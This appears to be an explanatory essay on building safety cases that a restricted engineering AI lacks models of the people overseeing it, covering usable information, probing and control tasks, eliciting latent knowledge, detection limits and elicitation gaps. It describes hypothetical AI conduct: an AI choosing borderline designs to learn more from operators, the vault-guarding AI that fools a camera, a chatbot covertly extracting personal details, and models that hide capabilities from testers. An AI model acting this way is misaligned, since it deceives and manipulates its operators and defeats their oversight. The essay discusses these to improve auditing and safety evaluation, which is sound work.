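Suppose an operator rejects a design exactly when the report and the drawing use different units, and each is equally likely to be metric or imperial, independently of the other. A reader who can only add up separate clues has zero usable information about the decision, because knowing the units in one document doesn't change the chance of rejection. A reader who can compare the two predicts every decision and so has one full bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about networks, where a representation can hold a lot of information about something in a form too nonlinear for a linear reader to use.

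Suppose someone adds a column to the data that records whether the units match. The column only restates what the data already contained, but the first reader can now predict every decision too. Computation has created usable information, which the data-processing inequality would rule out for ordinary information. Xu and colleagues consider this a strength of the measure, because it describes what happens when a network learns useful features from raw data. For a safety case, it means that an AI can increase the information it can use through computation alone, without receiving new data.

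Auditors can estimate usable information reliably. The error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so four times as many samples halve it. But the guarantee covers only the set of methods that the auditor chose. A reader with all those methods and some extra ones can never predict worse, and may predict much better. (Usable information, Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | X), can still occasionally shrink, because a stronger reader may also guess better without seeing the data.) So if an auditor's small model can predict operators' decisions from the training data, its accuracy is only a minimum for what a stronger AI could achieve, and if the small model fails, the stronger AI may still succeed. This is one reason some people think that hiding facts from a system that keeps improving must eventually fail.

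Finzi and colleagues ran experiments that show how much the reader's resources can matter. They define *epiplexity* as the amount of structure that a reader with limited computing power can extract from data, leaving aside whatever looks random to that reader. In one experiment they trained language models on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. The model saw a random starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 updates. Three rules, all equally short, gave very different results:

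- Under rule 15, the model quickly learned to predict perfectly, and there was little structure to find.
- Under rule 30, it made no progress at all.
- Under rule 54, its predictions improved slowly and kept improving as it used more computation.

An auditor who stopped early would have reported far less structure than rule 54 contains, but stopping early would have made no difference for rule 30. Nobody knows whether the traces of human psychology in engineering data are more like rule 54 or rule 30, and probably some are like each.

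A second experiment used two versions of the same chess game records, one with the moves before the final position and one with the final position first. With little computing power, models extracted about the same amount of structure from both. With more computing power, they extracted more from the second version, probably because working out the moves from the final position requires a better understanding of the board. A test with a small model would not have shown this difference.

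Finzi and colleagues expect the amount of extractable structure to generally grow with computing power, though they found an exception. Their measure counts all kinds of structure, so a designer can't use it to determine how much concerns people.

### What neutral tasks give away

Kumar and Garrabrant concede in *Thoughts on Human Models* that even tasks that seem independent of humans leak some information about where they came from. An engineering task such as designing a transit system is hard even to state without describing the people who will ride it. Abstract puzzles leak more if the people who set them chose disguised versions of a human problem.

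The engineering AI's data would be full of such traces. Stair heights reveal the length of human legs, and screens with three colours of pixel reveal something about human colour vision. Most of these traces concern bodies and aren't much use for manipulation, but some concern minds. A standard that limits how many alarms may sound in an hour suggests that operators start ignoring alarms when there are too many. A rule that passenger lifts need stronger ropes than goods lifts shows that designers consider dropping people worse than dropping goods.

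Auditors can record where each file came from, search for names and psychological vocabulary, and report how much a filter removed. They can also pick a target, such as operators' past decisions, and measure how well a specified model predicts it from the data. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of usable information for single examples, which auditors could use to rank files by how much each one helps the model predict the target. A file can score below zero if the model would predict the target better without it.

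Auditors can count only the information they thought to look for. A search for "supervisor" won't find the alarm standard, and testing each file separately won't show what the operator numbers and the shift rota reveal when combined. The share of files a filter removes is also a poor measure of the share of information it removes. Experiments on models trained with filtered data can show what a particular model failed to learn, but they don't measure how much information the data still contain.

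Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, showed how much a capable reader can infer about people from ordinary text they write. They collected 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and asked nine language models to infer eight attributes of the writers, including age, income and place of birth. The models' first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and one of their top three guesses was right up to 95% of the time. In one example, a writer complained about getting stuck at an intersection while waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 inferred that they lived in Melbourne, where this manoeuvre is common.

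After software removed personal information from the text, the models could still infer many attributes, including location and age, from remaining clues such as regional slang.

The 85% is probably too high for text in general, because Staab and colleagues chose forums where people were likely to reveal such things. They also counted an answer as right if it matched a label they had assigned by reading the profile, sometimes with the help of a search engine. But language models have improved a lot since 2023, so current ones would probably infer more.

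For the engineering AI, the larger difference is that GPT-4 already had information about Melbourne's traffic rules. A restricted system without it could not infer from "hook turn" where the writer lived. The experiment is good evidence that filters leave information behind, but weaker evidence that an AI without background knowledge could use it. Lacking that knowledge prevents the AI from making some of these inferences, but it could make more of them as it gathers the missing background.

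### A budget for what arrives in use

The engineering AI could receive some of that background after training. Suppose operators send it 1,000 queries of 200 words each. At six characters per word, including the space, that is 1.2 million characters.

The amount of information in a text depends on how predictable the text is. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how well four language models could predict the next piece of a text. On ordinary web pages, the predictions kept improving as the models were given more of the text, up to about 10,000 characters. They infer that, if the improvement comes from a reader gradually working out what kind of text it is, each character must carry less than half a bit once the reader knows. One bit per character is therefore a fairly generous allowance for a reader who knows English well.

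This estimate may be too low for the engineering AI. To a system that has seen little English, the queries also carry information about English itself, such as which words go together. The absolute limit is eight bits per character, which is what a computer commonly uses to store one, or 9.6 million bits in total.

The budget below counts one bit per character and adds three smaller channels. It assumes that one query in ten gets a 50-word correction, that the operator approves or rejects every design, and that the AI can see the minute of the day when each query arrives. The figures for the share of information that concerns people are invented.

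| Channel | Ceiling in bits | Assumed share about people | Bits about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of 1,000 queries | 1,200,000 | 1% | 12,000 |
| 100 written corrections | 30,000 | 10% | 3,000 |
| 1,000 approvals or rejections | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Arrival times | about 10,500 | 10% | about 1,050 |
| Total | about 1,240,000 | | about 16,000 |

The ceilings can safely be added, because several messages together can't contain more information than the sum of their separate maximums. The last column is only as accurate as the assumed shares. With these shares, the four channels together bring in about twice as much information about people as the gigabyte of training data did, even though the text of the queries takes up just over a megabyte. This is plausible because the designers vetted the training data to keep out information about people, whereas operators write queries about what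 they want and when they need it.

The AI can also affect how much it learns. If an operator approves 95% of its designs, each decision carries only about 0.29 bits. The AI could raise that to nearly one bit by submitting borderline designs. Staab and colleagues tested a more blatant version with a chatbot that made pleasant conversation while secretly steering it towards personal details. The approach worked on simulated users.

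The ceiling is more useful when the channel is narrow. Suppose the operator can send back only "approve" or "reject", and the AI is trying to learn whether this operator prefers short or long reports. At the approval rates above, each decision gives the AI about 0.03 bits of information on that question. However well it reasons, the AI needs at least 33 decisions to collect the full bit. If the designers erased its memory after every working day of 20 decisions, it could never collect more than about 0.6 bits.

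This is a real limit, and the designers could calculate it in advance, but it still allows good guesses. An AI that tried each style ten times and then chose the one with more approvals would pick the right style about 82% of the time. The designers would have to erase its memory more often, which is a control measure like monitoring, or make sure that a good guess about report style couldn't cause an accident.

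### Does oversight teach the system about people?

Designers usually count human feedback as a safety measure, so the written corrections in the budget raise an awkward question. Garrabrant discussed this question with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, in February 2021, when they compared AI systems that do only science with systems that learn from people who break problems into steps and oversee the AI's work.

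Shah argued that what an AI learns about people depends mainly on its task and hardly at all on who gives the feedback, so human overseers could train a very capable physics AI that still didn't know much about humans. Garrabrant replied that the overseers also judge how the AI goes about its work, and that this judgement draws on much of what makes them human, even if the task doesn't.

Shah then restated the point in a way both could provisionally accept. Feedback on results can be fairly independent of people, since a bridge design either carries the load or doesn't. Feedback on the reasoning process is less so, because there doesn't seem to be a neutral standard for good reasoning that overseers could apply without revealing how they think. He guessed that process feedback might multiply the human information in a physics AI by ten, a number he said he had made up, but add perhaps 1%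 for an AI that does sales or marketing.

The budget suggests the factor could be larger. A yes or no carries at most one bit, while a 50-word comment can carry about 300. Most of those 300 bits would probably concern the design, but even a tenth of them would be far more than a yes or no can reveal.

The engineering AI's designers therefore face a trade-off. If software checks every design and people never comment on the AI's reasoning, the AI learns less about people, but its reasoning may develop in ways that nobody understands. Human comments may catch bad reasoning early, but they also teach the AI what reviewers notice and like. Shah still preferred oversight because he thought it would probably be good enough to prevent manipulation. Garrabrant was more pessimistic about oversight and wanted researchers to study both approaches because they carry different kinds of risk.

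He hoped that inspectors might one day be able to look inside a system and check whether it contained anything about humans. He thought ordinary mutual information wouldn't work for this, partly because nobody can compute it for a large system. He wanted to use what he called "logical mutual information", but admitted that nobody had yet defined it.

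## What can probing a network's internals show about human content?

Inspectors usually look inside a network with a *probe*, a small model trained to read a chosen property from the network's internal activity. A high probe score, properly checked, can be strong evidence that the network holds some human content. But the safety case needs evidence that the network holds none, and a low score is much weaker evidence of that.

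### How a probing experiment works

Suppose the engineering AI serves many plants, and inspectors want to know whether it represents how cautious each operator is.

1. *They choose a property and label examples.* They call an operator cautious if that person rejects more than half of all designs. They collect 10,000 queries from 200 operators and label each query "cautious" or "not cautious".
2. *They record activations.* A network processes a query in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. The inspectors run every query through the AI and save the list, h, from one layer.
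3. *They train a small classifier.* A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability: p = σ(w·h + b). Training changes only the weights w and the constant b, so the AI itself stays as it was.
4. *They test the probe on held-out data,* meaning queries that they didn't use to train it.

Even if the probe is right 91% of the time, the inspectors need to make three comparisons before they can conclude that the AI has inferred who is cautious.

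Researchers should repeat the probing experiment on an *untrained network*, which has the same structure but random weights. Random layers pass on much of their input in scrambled form, so a probe can do well on a network that has learned nothing. Researchers should also train a classifier on the *raw input*, here the text of the queries. If cautious operators write "please double-check", a probe could detect their caution from that phrase even if the AI has inferred nothing about them.

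The remaining comparison is a *control task*, which measures how much the probe could achieve by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced it for probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model from 2018. They gave each distinct word a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. Grammar can't explain random labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which label belongs to which word. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two scores:

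selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A larger probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes are about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the larger one memorises so well that its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

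Selectivity also changed the comparison with an untrained network. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on the untrained network, but selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the probe on the untrained network was relying more on recognising individual words. If so, the similar scores don't show that the second layer had learned almost nothing about grammar.

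For the engineering AI, inspectors could give each operator a random label and attach it to all of that operator's queries. If the probe scores 84% on these labels, its selectivity is only 7 points, and much of the original 91% may come from recognising individual operators. This should worry the designers, even though a researcher would normally treat it as a weak result. The probe can recognise operators only if the activations differ between operators, and an AI that can tell operators apart can learn each one's habits.

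The inspectors could then test whether the AI represents anything beyond the operator's identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem, in which a probe might succeed just by detecting a state's position in the chain of reasoning. Its control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of its main probes beat that control. The inspectors could similarly shuffle approvals and rejections within each operator's record.

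Researchers disagree about how to interpret control tasks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task with random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By this measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the paper suggested otherwise. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone.

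Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, puts the raw-input comparison on a scale. The *floor* is the score that a simple reading of the input achieves, the *ceiling* is the best possible score, and the gap between them is the *headroom*. The useful figure is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If query text alone predicts caution 85% of the time and the ceiling is 100%, the probe's 91% accuracy closes (91 − 85) / (100 − 85), or 40%, of the gap between them.

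Garg applied this to a well-known claim that Llama-2 language models represent where places are. Worldwide, the spelling of place names alone explained 61% of the variation in location, while the published probes explained 88% and 91%, so the models clearly add information beyond spelling. Within New York City, spelling explained 33% and the probes explained 22% and 36%. Those scores are not good evidence that the models have a map of the city.

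### A network that learned how well people play chess

The closest existing experiment to the engineering AI's situation is about chess. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two networks to predict the next character in records of 16 million games that people had played online. Each record was a string of moves such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". Karvonen didn't give the networks the rules of chess or any information about the players, but they still learned to make legal moves more than 99% of the time.

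The database also listed every player's Elo rating, a measure of skill that rises with wins and falls with losses. Karvonen used the ratings only for probes, training them on 10,000 games that the networks hadn't seen and testing them on another 10,000.

Karvonen first had the probe predict the white player's exact rating at a point between turns 25 and 35 of the game. It was off by 150 points on average, against 215 for a probe on an untrained network. Most players in the database had similar ratings, which made small errors easy to achieve and real differences hard to detect, so Karvonen instead had the probe distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The table gives the accuracy of the best probe on each network, and of probes that read the contents of each square of the board.

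| Network | Contents of a square | Skill of the player |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 99.6% | 90.5% |
| 8 layers, trained | 99.1% | 88.6% |
| 16 layers, untrained | 74.7% | 69.3% |
| 8 layers, untrained | 75.0% | 70.2% |

Training therefore added about 20 points to the skill score. To check whether the networks used this information, Karvonen averaged their activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players. The result was a "skill vector" that could be added to a network's activations during play.

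The effect was largest in games that began with 20 random moves. The 16-layer network won 16.7% of those games against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish. Adding the skill vector raised its win rate to 43.2%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 5.9%. Karvonen suggests that the network may have treated the random opening as weak play and so predicted more weak moves. Consistent with this, the skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill.

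This is a case of reconstruction. The training data did not state that players differ in skill, or that there were players at all, but the networks learned to estimate the players' skill because doing so helped them predict the next character. This estimate counts as a human model.

Representing a player's skill is far from representing their psychology, though. Skill is a single quantity that affects nearly every move, so a network has many chances to learn it. The experiment does not show that the networks represented what a player believed or wanted, or that they could have influenced a player. They may not even have represented the player's skill, since the same probe and vector might work on a network that tracked only the quality of recent moves.

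Karvonen also reports no control task and no classifier trained directly on the moves, so it is unclear how much of the 90.5% a simple count of blunders would achieve.

The chess networks differ most from the engineering AI in their training. Karvonen's data consisted entirely of human decisions, and the networks were trained to predict them. An AI that learns from load calculations, with software checking the answers, gains little from modelling people. But if its developers first trained it to predict human engineers' drawings and specifications, that training would reward modelling the engineers, just as the chess networks' training rewarded modelling the players.

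### What human content looks like in ordinary language models

Probing models trained on a lot of text about people can show what inspectors might look for. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) probed the chatbot LLaMa2Chat-13B for four facts about its user. They had language models write 13,900 conversations in which the user played a given role, such as an older adult or a person with little schooling. Linear probes then identified the user's age group with 98% accuracy, gender with 94%, education with 96% and socioeconomic status with 97%.

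Garg later found that these scores prove little. A classifier given only the words of the conversations scored 92% to 98%, and none of the four probes clearly beat it. The conversations were written to reveal the attribute, so it was more or less stated in the text.

Chen and colleagues got better evidence by shifting the activations towards one kind of user or another, then asking questions whose answers might depend on the user, such as how to style hair for a formal event. GPT-4 judged that the answers changed as expected in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the user attribute. In one example, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers shifted the activations towards a low-status user, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

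Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) extended this work to 13 attributes and three newer models in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. To read what a model believes about its user, whether or not it is true, they asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user and trained probes to predict its answers. They also trained older-style probes on prompts that stated or strongly hinted at the attribute. These older-style probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 there.

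This matters for a safety case because inspectors who relied on the older probes could have concluded that the models formed only vague impressions of their users, when training the probes on different examples would have revealed much more.

Holmov and colleagues also found that changing what a model believed about the user's intentions made it more or less likely to refuse the same harmful request.

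A representation of what other people believe is closer to what a model would need to manipulate them. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for such representations in Mistral-7B, a small language model. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only some versions. Zhu and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a statement about the milk was true and whether Noor would think it was.

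They put a separate probe on each *attention head*, a component that moves information from one part of the text to another. Probes on many heads could detect whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads could not detect what Noor thought, but those on a small group in the middle layers could, with over 80% accuracy. An inspector who sampled a few heads at random would probably have missed that group.

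Mistral's answers would also have misled an inspector. In stories where the character, like Noor, hadn't seen the change, the model answered two-option questions about the character's belief correctly only 33% of the time, worse than guessing. Zhu and colleagues raised this to 66% by pushing the activations in a direction their probes had found, while a random direction left it at 33%. The same push lowered accuracy from 95% to 85% in stories where the character did see the change. The model evidently contained some information about other people's beliefs that it wasn't using well.

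Later researchers have found similar signs in models that process video. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that many attention heads in one such model capture what a protagonist believes, and *Video-Only ToM* (2026) also uses probes on individual heads. In simulated social experiments, *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) reads traits such as appetite for risk from a much larger language model. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that representations of other people's beliefs are less stable than representations of the facts, and can shift with irrelevant changes in wording.

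### Why finding nothing proves little

All of these researchers knew what they were looking for and had reason to expect it. Inspectors of a restricted system would have neither advantage, and they would be hoping to find nothing. The danger for a safety case is that they would miss human content the system does contain. Baselines and control tasks don't help much with this, because they guard against finding content that isn't there.

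Inspectors can find only the properties they thought to look for, and they have to define those properties in the way the network represents them. For example, Othello-GPT is a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Players place discs of their own colour and flip their opponent's, so tracking the board requires tracking the flips. Garg trained linear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, and they were right about 74% of the time. That is worse than the 80% achieved by a classifier that used only who had placed each disc and ignored flips.

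A linear probe scored 99% when the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the viewpoint of the player about to move. The network represented the whole board, but organised it by whose turn it was instead of by colour. An inspector who probed only for colour could reasonably have reported that the network didn't keep track of flips.

A more powerful probe would have given a hint, since a nonlinear one scored 89% on the original labels. Cautious inspectors should therefore try powerful probes as well as simple ones. Positive results from powerful probes are harder to interpret, though, because these probes can learn the task by themselves, as Hewitt and Liang's control tasks show. Negative results are still not conclusive, because the rest of the AI may be able to use information that the probe can't.

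The content might also not exist yet when the inspectors look. The mathematician who has never considered 333 has no stored answer for a probe to find. Similarly, the engineering AI may not predict an operator's reaction while calculating the load on a beam, because the prediction wouldn't help. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by adding "I think the age of this user is" to the conversation, which prompts the chatbot to infer the user's age, and reading the activations at the end of those words. The engineering AI may not understand any such sentence. Its inspectors could instead record activations on tasks where predicting an operator would be useful, but they would have to guess which tasks those are.

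Finally, a system that never met the word "human" could represent people as regularities in its data source. It might have learned that documents from source 17 are rejected more often when they are long, and that the effect is stronger late in a sequence. This pattern fairly describes a tired supervisor, but the AI represents it in the same way as the drift of a sensor that heats up. A probe trained on labels such as "believes" or "is afraid" would find nothing. A probe for "likely to reject a long document" might find the pattern, but only if the inspectors already suspected that habit.

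Some researchers draw conclusions about a network from a failed probe. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) trains probes to tell true statements from false ones, tests them on increasingly unfamiliar material, and interprets poor performance as a sign that the network's knowledge isn't robust. That inference may be reasonable in a study of how well models know things, but it would be reckless in a safety case. Poor performance could also mean that the inspectors trained their probe on the wrong examples, as the older probes in Holmov and colleagues' experiment show.

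### Getting the network to report what it knows

If the inspectors can't guess how the AI represents people, they might train it to tell them, but it would be hard to know whether to believe its answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) made this a research problem in its own right. *Latent knowledge* is information that a system holds or can readily derive but doesn't show in its ordinary outputs.

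"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI picks actions that lead to footage that looks good. Some of those actions might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor must represent the trick in some form, since it forecasts the footage correctly, but the people watching see only a diamond.

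Christiano and colleagues consider adding a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The developers train it on simple cases in which people know the right answer, and hope that it stays honest in cases they can't check. But two very different reporters would give perfect answers in training:

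- A *direct translator* works out what the predictor knows and puts it into human terms.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from watching the footage, and says that.

The two kinds of reporter give different answers only when the footage fools people, which is when the developers need the reporter. Training on cases that people understand can't separate them. If people sometimes mislabel these simple cases, training even favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

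If the engineering AI really has no model of humans, the dishonest reporter would be harder for training to find, because it has to simulate a human. But the inspectors' training answers would help to supply that model, as written corrections do. The designers would have to train the reporter on a copy of the AI and never deploy that copy. They would also need some way to tell whether the copy's knowledge of people was there before the questions started.

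Even an honest reporter may have trouble translating what a network represents into human terms. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that represents what is at every point in space, while people think about whether the diamond is in the vault or in a robber's pack. Someone can work out where the diamond is from the predictor's description. Getting from "source 17 returns long documents" to "the night supervisor is impatient" is harder, because the AI may have no concept of a person to translate from. It could then honestly answer no when asked whether it knows anything about people.

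In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic about significant progress within a year, but nearly five years later there is still no accepted general solution. There is also a proof that no training strategy based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect. The proof doesn't rule out methods that use a network's internals, and much of the hope now lies with these. Holmov and colleagues' probes don't solve the problem, because they rely on the assumption that a model's multiple-choice answers are its real beliefs. That assumption is probably fine for a chatbot with no reason to hide its opinion of the user, but a safety case that has to hold "even if it tried" can't rest on it.

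### Searching without naming the property first

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described a newer tool, the *Jacobian lens*, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens measures how a network's activations affect what it eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that this identifies the concepts a model is "poised to verbalize" at a given moment, even if it never writes them down.

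With the lens, the inspectors wouldn't need to label examples or choose a property in advance. If they applied it while the AI was designing a turbine and found something like "reviewer" or "tired", they would have good reason to stop and investigate. An ordinary probe would have detected this only if someone had built one for reviewers' tiredness.

An empty result would still leave much of the network unexamined. The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which a small part of brain activity becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while most processing stays automatic. Gurnee and colleagues argue that language models have something similar. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), a commentary by two neuroscientists, locates it within a band of intermediate layers. If most of a network's processing happens outside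 the workspace, a habit of attaching short reports to weak designs could operate there without the AI ever being ready to put it into words.

The lens also depends on the network having suitable words. An AI that outputs only dimensions and circuit layouts can't write "tired" as a language model can. Inspectors might find that the restricted AI is poised to output a shorter document, but would then have to work out why.

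### How small a dose could a probe detect?

A negative result would be more informative if the inspectors knew how often their probe misses a human model. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that the AI has some kind of human model, and that the probe raises a false alarm 5% of the time. If the probe misses 40% of real human models, a negative result lowers their estimate from 30% to about 15%. If it misses only 5%, the estimate falls to about 2%. Nobody can currently say which miss rate is closer to the true one.

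Chemists have a similar problem when a test finds no lead in drinking water. They report a *detection limit*, the smallest amount that the test reliably finds, which they establish with samples that contain known amounts. Inspectors could do the same with siblings of the engineering AI:

1. Train siblings on the same restricted data, with a known dose of human material mixed in. One group gets none, and others get 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 or a million words.
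2. Choose the probe and its pass mark before testing the dosed siblings. Set the mark so that only one in 20 siblings with no human material exceeds it.
3. Find the smallest dose at which the probe flags at least 95% of the siblings, and check that it also does so at every larger dose.

If the limit turned out to be 100,000 words, a clean result would mean that the AI had probably learned less about people than a sibling learns from 100,000 words. This claim is modest, but a regulator could use it, unlike a report that the probe found nothing.

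The experiment needs many siblings. If the probe flags 20 out of 20, the inspectors can be 95% confident only that it catches at least 86% of such systems. To be equally confident that it catches at least 95%, they would need 59 out of 59. Testing five doses would therefore require 295 siblings. Karvonen's smaller chess network took 72 hours to train on one consumer graphics card, so training 295 networks of that size would take about nine days on 100 such cards. Training that many siblings of a large commercial system would be too expensive, so the designers would have to argue that a limit measured on small siblings also holds for the full-sized AI.

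The probe's detection limit also has to be below the dose that makes a system dangerous. Suppose siblings can learn which report style an operator prefers from 200 recorded decisions, but the probe detects nothing until they have been trained on 10,000. A clean result would then not show that the system is safe. The inspectors would have to test both what the siblings can do and what the probe can detect at each dose.

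Nobody seems to have published such a series for human material, though there are partial precedents. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) looks for traces of extra training in a network's activations and compares them with the ordinary differences between training runs. In one part of the study, the method could only have flagged an effect about three times as large as expected, and a known positive case didn't stand out either. The paper calls that part uninformative and draws no conclusion from the lack of a signal, and safety cases should treat a failed probe the same way.

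*Beyond the greenwash* (2026) uses known doses of training, though the training is in ecological values. Its main behavioural score separated trained models from untrained ones but ranked the trained models in reverse, so the most lightly trained looked the most heavily trained. A second score also failed to recover the order. These results show that a measure can detect whether training happened and still be useless for judging how much. Both scores measured outward behaviour, so they don't show that probes would fail in the same way.

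A small first trial could use chess. Researchers could train networks like Karvonen's on games between computer programs, add a different known number of human games to each training set, and see how many it takes for the skill probe to work. The networks trained without human games would be the most interesting. Computer programs also play at different strengths, so the probe might detect human players' skill even in these networks. That would suggest that part of what looks like a model of humans comes from learning chess.

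The hardest part would be choosing the right kind of dose. A sibling that has read "people check less carefully when they are tired" may store that fact very differently from an AI that inferred it from rejected drawings. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) plants the same quirk in different models, matches how strongly they show it, and finds that how easily researchers can detect it from the models' internals still depends heavily on the training method and data. A detection limit measured on siblings trained on psychology textbooks might therefore be far too optimistic for knowledge that an AI has reconstructed. The designers would do better to make siblings in several ways, including some that learn about people only from records of human decisions, and to rely on the worst limit they find.

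## Why does a failed test show only the least a system can do?

Testers can learn about the engineering AI without looking inside it, by asking it to predict which designs an operator will reject and counting how often it's right. If it does no better than a coin toss, the result shows only that it failed with the instructions, tools and time it had. Other testers might have got better predictions from it, so the designers can't conclude from this result that it is unable to predict operators.

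*Elicitation* is the effort to draw out a system's best performance through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a system can do and the best that testers have got it to do. An inability argument needs this gap to be small, so Dassanayake and colleagues count failed manipulation tests as evidence only after a red team (testers who play the attacker) has tried to draw the ability out.

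### What the gap is

Ability always means ability in some setting. Let A be the set of methods the setting allows, meaning every prompt, tool, time limit and course of training that the AI might meet there. Let s(m) be the AI's average score with method m, and let T be the methods the testers tried. Then

ability = the highest s(m) for any m in A

measured ability = the highest s(m) for any m in T

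elicitation gap = ability − measured ability

Every method in T is also in A, so measured ability can't exceed ability, and the gap can't be negative.

Real scores can break this rule because of noise or contamination. To see the effect of noise, suppose the AI's true success rate is 50% with every method, and testers try 20 methods on 100 questions each. Luck typically moves each result by about 5 points, so the best of the 20 will average about 59%. Testers can correct for this by running the winning method again on fresh questions. Contamination happens when the AI has already seen the answers or learns them during the test.

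Without those two problems, a high score proves that the AI can predict operators. A low score shows only the least it can do, while the safety case requires an upper bound on its ability. *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on how badly a model will score on some measure of risk in use. A test result alone doesn't provide that bound. The designers also have to argue that the AI can't do much better than it did in the test, and they can't observe how much better it could do.

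It is also hard to decide what belongs in A. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, say that a model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and *possesses* it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the capability. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask a language model to imitate a professional translator, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary. They think it is difficult to show that a model lacks a capability even on this definition, because the right prompt may be hard to find.

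The engineering AI's designers can't adopt the definition unchanged. A month of operators' decisions might work like the dictionary, so testers could reasonably leave those decisions out of a prompt. But the AI will have them anyway after a month at the plant.

### Prompts, tools and computing time

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much developers could improve a model after its main training was over. To compare very different methods, they asked how much more computation the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. If a model trained with computation C does as well with a new tool as a plain model trained with C′, the gain is C′/C. These are some of their estimates:

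| Method | Gain, as a multiple of training computation | One-time cost, as a share of training | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one language benchmark | none | 5 to 50 times the original |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| Training to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, maths and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
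| Writing 100 answers and letting a trained checker choose | over 26 on a maths benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 times |

Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers and don't have high confidence in any single figure. Many of the gains apply only to a narrow range of tasks. But the methods are so cheap that testers have little excuse for skipping them, and anyone who gets hold of a model after the tests can afford them too.

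More recent measurements show that a model can fail a test because its computation at run time is limited. Language models read and write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and testers usually cap the number a model may use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a practice network for cyberattacks, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. AISI found that no model could complete it with a cap below 30 million tokens. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and testers can mistake the effect of a low cap for a missing ability.

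Even a test with a large token budget may understate what a system can do. In April 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens on its practice networks. Performance was still improving at that limit, and AISI expected it to improve further with more tokens. In a study of seven benchmarks, larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25 percent, and newer models gained the most, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*.

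Testers sometimes deliberately set a low cap on the number of tokens a model can use. AISI uses a cap of 2.5 million tokens to measure its published trend in cyber ability. The cap keeps results comparable between models, and ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that without it, the models would succeed too often for AISI to calculate the trend. But a safety case shouldn't quote the capped figure as the most a model can do.

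The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that allowing more tokens brings diminishing returns, and that performance levels off at some token budget for the models of any one period. That budget has grown over time. So if designers allow ten times as many tokens and see no change, they have evidence that this version of their AI has leveled off, but next year's version may level off at a much larger budget.

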